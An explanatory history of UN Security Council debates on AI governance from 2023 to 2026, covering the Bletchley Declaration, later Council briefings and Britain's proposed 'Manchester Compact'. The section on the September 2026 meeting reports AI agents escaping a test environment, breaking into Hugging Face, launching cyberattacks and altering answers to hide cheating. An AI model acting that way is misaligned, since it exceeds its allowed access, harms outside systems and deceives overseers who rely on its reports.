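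Russia's Polyanskiy opposed any "supranational oversight bodies for AI" and any attempt by one country to impose its rules on another, but he wanted governments to take the lead in regulating technology companies. He also spoke at some length about inequality, noting that 89% of people in Europe had internet access, compared with only 25% in low-income countries. As an example from Russia, he cited a code of ethics that its big technology companies had written, which placed no legal obligations on them.

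Russia could not have stopped the General Assembly from creating the kind of body Guterres wanted, because no country has a veto there. But inspectors would still have needed permission to enter Russia.

### The end of the meeting

The meeting closed at 12.15 p.m., two hours and ten minutes after Cleverly opened it. The Council took no vote and agreed no resolution or statement. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the meeting as "No voting". The Council's annual report records only the meeting and the letter with Britain's concept note.

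Themed meetings sometimes produce an agreed text. On 3 August, the United States chaired a meeting on famine under the same broad agenda item, and the Council adopted a presidential statement, a formal text that all 15 members have to accept. But the Council adopted only six of these in 2023, and most of the other themed meetings under that item, like the one on AI, ended without an agreed text. Britain had not asked for a text on AI. To get one, it would have needed the agreement of Russia, whose delegate had just questioned whether the Council should be holding the discussion.

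## What followed, from the Bletchley summit to the Council's 2026 meetings

The Security Council agreed nothing on AI in July 2023, so Britain hoped to secure an international text at the Bletchley Park summit that November. In the weeks before the summit, Cleverly argued publicly for inviting China.

### China's invitation

Cleverly went to Beijing on 30 August 2023, the most senior British minister to do so in five years. According to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, he had argued that isolating China, the world's second-largest economy, would be a mistake, and that Britain needed its help with problems such as climate change. On 19 September he confirmed that Britain had invited China to the summit. He said the government could not keep the British public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech".

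This was a better argument than the one he had made in New York, where he said only that AI "knows no borders". British ministers have no authority over Chinese AI companies, so talking to the Chinese government is one of the few things they can do. But China's attendance at a two-day conference would make the British public safer only if it changed what Chinese developers did afterwards, and Cleverly did not say how it might.

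Some members of his own party wanted China kept out. HuffPost UK reported that Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, objected that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with it "only makes us look weak". It had also just emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. (He denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025.)

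Duncan Smith's objection was awkwardly close to what Cleverly himself had written in March, in his foreword to the technology strategy, that "the free world" should shape global standards. Cleverly replied to his critics in general terms, saying that Britain would protect its institutions, work with its partners, and engage with China where that served the national interest. This is a fair answer to the charge of weakness, since a government can catch spies and negotiate at the same time, but it leaves open what Britain would do if China joined the talks and wanted different standards.

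### The Bletchley Declaration

China attended the summit and, on 1 November 2023, joined 27 other countries and the European Union in agreeing the Bletchley Declaration. Russia was not a signatory. Eight of the 15 countries that had sat on the Security Council in July signed in their own name.

The governments wrote that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse them or because developers fail to keep them under control and in line with what humans want. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response, and meet again, but the Declaration contains no binding rules.

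The Bletchley Declaration's list of risks differs a good deal from Cleverly's in July. Both include disinformation, and the Declaration's concern about biotechnology overlaps with his warning about weapons of mass destruction. The Declaration also covers cyberattacks and the loss of human control, which he had left out. But it omits the military half of his speech, which covered strategic stability, deterrence and accountability for lethal decisions. Whether or not officials planned it, Britain had raised the military risks with the Council and the loss of control at a summit that Russia did not attend.

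On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading AI companies to work together on testing new models before and after release. This was a step towards the testing that Jack Clark had asked the Council for in July. China was not part of the group, although Cleverly had argued that nobody could be kept safe without it.

Cleverly had also launched the AI for Development programme in a speech in New York on 18 September. It aimed to help poorer countries, at first in Africa, build and use their own AI, but it did not offer them a larger role in making the rules for the technology. At Bletchley, Britain pledged £38 million to the programme, Canada £20.5 million and the Gates Foundation £24.7 million, about £83 million in all.

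Sunak moved Cleverly to the Home Office on 13 November, eleven days after the summit ended. He said less about AI in his new job, but in February 2024 he told The Times that people working for hostile states such as Russia and Iran could use AI-made deepfakes to interfere in the coming general election. Disinformation was also the risk he had been surest about in the Council debate in July 2023. He left government when the Conservatives lost the election in July 2024.

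### The Council's later meetings

The Council did not hold another formal meeting on AI for 17 months. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) counts the American event of December 2024 as the second such meeting.

| Date | Presidency and chair | Outside experts | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2024 | United States: Antony Blinken, Secretary of State | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford University) | None |
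| 24 September 2025 | South Korea: President Lee Jae Myung | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Yejin Choi (Stanford University) | None |
| 23 September 2026 | France: Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | Yoshua Bengio (UN scientific panel), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | None reported |

At the first of these, Guterres listed the progress made since 2023, all of it outside the Council. According to Global Issues' *Humanity's fate can't be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024), he mentioned the Global Digital Compact, which governments had adopted at a UN summit, and two General Assembly resolutions on cooperation and on helping countries build their skills. A third resolution, on military AI, was due within days. Brazil had argued in 2023 that the Assembly was the best place for a long-term discussion, and in practice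 it had become the main one.

The South Korean event was an open debate, so countries outside the Council could speak. Heads of state and government attended (UN News, 2025). Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, said that AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years and that scientists still did not know how to design systems that would always follow instructions. David Lammy, by then Britain's Deputy Prime Minister, said the only way forward was "resilience", the last of Cleverly's four principles.

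The American position had hardened most. In 2023 the United States had invited other countries to endorse a political declaration on military AI. The UN press release on the 2025 debate, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*, quotes the American speaker as saying his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He also called a fixation on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress.

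With the permanent members so divided, four Council members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued their own joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomed the statement for recognising both the promise and the risks of AI. The Council's other 11 members, including Britain, did not sign it.

### Loss of control reaches the Council

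The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It took place during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders, where 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

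Incidents that summer had made the danger easier to describe. In July, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, cited Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during tests. Altman of OpenAI and Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council together two months after the break-in.

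Bengio told the ambassadors that agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He knew that many people saw the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, and replied that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He had much stronger evidence than Yi Zeng had for his warning of human extinction in 2023. The incidents prove that developers can lose control of agents for days at a time, but they don't show how likely people are to lose control for good, which depends on how capable the systems become and whether safeguards keep up.

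Altman and Amodei agreed with Bengio that the danger was serious. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. The briefers' proposals, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) described them, overlapped a good deal:

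- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it aligned, monitored and safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks.
- Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.
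- Delangue wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do. He warned against science-fiction imagery and thought the greatest risk was powerful AI in the hands of a few companies or countries.

Clark, of Anthropic, told the Council in 2023 that no standards existed for testing the most advanced systems. Three years later Anthropic was still asking for common tests, this time through Amodei, and its models had become far more capable.

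Bengio, who also called for governments to license frontier AI, disagreed with the companies about who was responsible for the pace. The companies say they are caught in a race in which anyone who slows down alone will be overtaken. Bengio called the race "the product of choices" and said of the companies' wish to slow down, "They can." He was right that nobody forces a company to train its next model. The companies' argument is still a good reason for common rules, since one firm's restraint does little if its rivals carry on, but it is a weak excuse for doing nothing in the meantime. A company could apply Altman's own test, strong evidence of safety before building, to itself without waiting for the UN.

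The United States rejected slowing down AI development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development or to constrain it with a new global structure. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In 2023, Cleverly had told the same chamber that governments "urgently need to shape" global governance. Altman and Amodei were thus asking the Council for standards that their own government did not want it to set. The United States can veto any Council resolution imposing them.

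China's position had changed less. Fu Cong, its ambassador, said that every country should be able to choose AI technology as it saw fit, and warned against cliques that force others to take sides. His predecessor had complained of "exclusive small clubs" in 2023. Fu also promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Such models spread the technology more widely, which Delangue also wanted, but a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copies.

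In 2023 Russia had doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. In 2026 its deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks meant above all ensuring human control over AI, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. He wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any dialogue to be between governments and by consensus. Russia had therefore accepted the language of human control but still opposed supranational oversight.

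Britain had changed its position the most on substance. Ed Miliband, the Foreign Secretary, said the companies' leaders were telling governments "in stark terms" that they could not be left to prevent disaster alone, and that "they are right". He wanted a single set of global standards for safe AI, where Cleverly had asked for unity on principles. But like Cleverly, who had pointed to the Bletchley summit, Miliband looked outside the Council for an agreement, to the G20, which Britain was to lead in 2027.

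France came closest to explaining why the Council should be involved, arguing that AI makes dual-use expertise in cyber, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit. The American speaker had made a similar argument in 2023. Barrot also urged countries to write common rules within the UN, but did not get the Council to adopt any.

### What became of the 2023 proposals

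In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. It is similar to the panel of climate scientists, one of three models Guterres had named for a UN body in 2023. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members, accompanies it. The panel can give governments the same evidence, but it cannot inspect a data centre or stop a company from releasing a model. Guterres evidently wanted more, because he asked for common baselines for frontier AI and a framework with "credible and independent oversight" at the Council's open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change on 24 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

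Guterres's proposal for a treaty on autonomous weapons has made less progress. In July 2023 he wanted governments to finish negotiating it by 2026, and he repeated that deadline to the Council in September 2025. At the November 2026 debate he said that "killer robots must have no place in our future", as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported. With five weeks of the year left, negotiations had still not begun, and he was calling on governments to launch them.

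He also repeated his call for humans alone to decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had affirmed that principle outside the UN in November 2024, but their statement is easier to abandon than a treaty and does not include the other nuclear powers.

The Council never set up the working group on AI that Zeng had proposed. *Aware but Unwired*, published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation in September 2026, concluded that the permanent members lacked the consensus to create a dedicated body or even a new agenda item. The paper examined how well the Council's existing machinery could deal with AI in military operations, in cyberattacks and other hostile acts short of war, and in conflict prevention.

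The researchers credited the Council with repeated debates and some statements, but found five practical gaps. It has no regular access to technical experts. It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. It struggles to establish who is responsible for an attack that involves AI. It has not worked out when AI might amount to a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the UN Charter, a finding that would allow it to impose sanctions or authorise force. It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

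They propose adapting existing mechanisms, for example by holding regular briefings on AI and using the expert panels that already monitor sanctions. That is more realistic than creating a new body, but they admit that the permanent members developing military AI will resist its regulation. They expect less resistance to the use of AI in peacekeeping and mediation. Council members discussed that use in an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026, and one of Britain's three questions in 2023 was about it.

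Switzerland's experiment with AI-written reports of ten Council meetings shows why such uses need checking. One of the reports, Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, covers the meeting that Cleverly chaired. Its machine-generated transcript has Guterres referring to principles on "Lethal Autonomous Women's Systems". The publishers warn readers to check everything against the official record.

The researchers at the Center on International Cooperation also argue that debates matter even without decisions. If states keep repeating an idea such as "meaningful human control", it may slowly become part of customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they must. This is possible, but states would have to agree on what the idea means. In 2026 Britain and Russia both supported human control, but Russia meant controls that each government would choose for itself.

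### The "Manchester Compact"

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that countries must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He considered this urgent because he believed AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). He had reached this view after talks with AI companies and the government's AI Security Institute, which dates from the time of the Bletchley summit. The institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

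Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, based on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

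These guardrails are far more specific about AI than Cleverly's four principles. A government could find out, for instance, whether a company had reported an incident or let in independent experts. None of the guardrails covers how armed forces use AI, so the risks to deterrence and strategic stability that Cleverly raised in 2023 would still need a separate agreement.

The G20 includes China, Russia and the United States, so it is broader than the G7, but most UN members do not belong to it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could use its presidency to secure global guardrails only if Washington and Beijing both supported them. The guardrail on reporting incidents probably has the best chance, because the two governments had already reached a narrow deal on AI incidents by the autumn.
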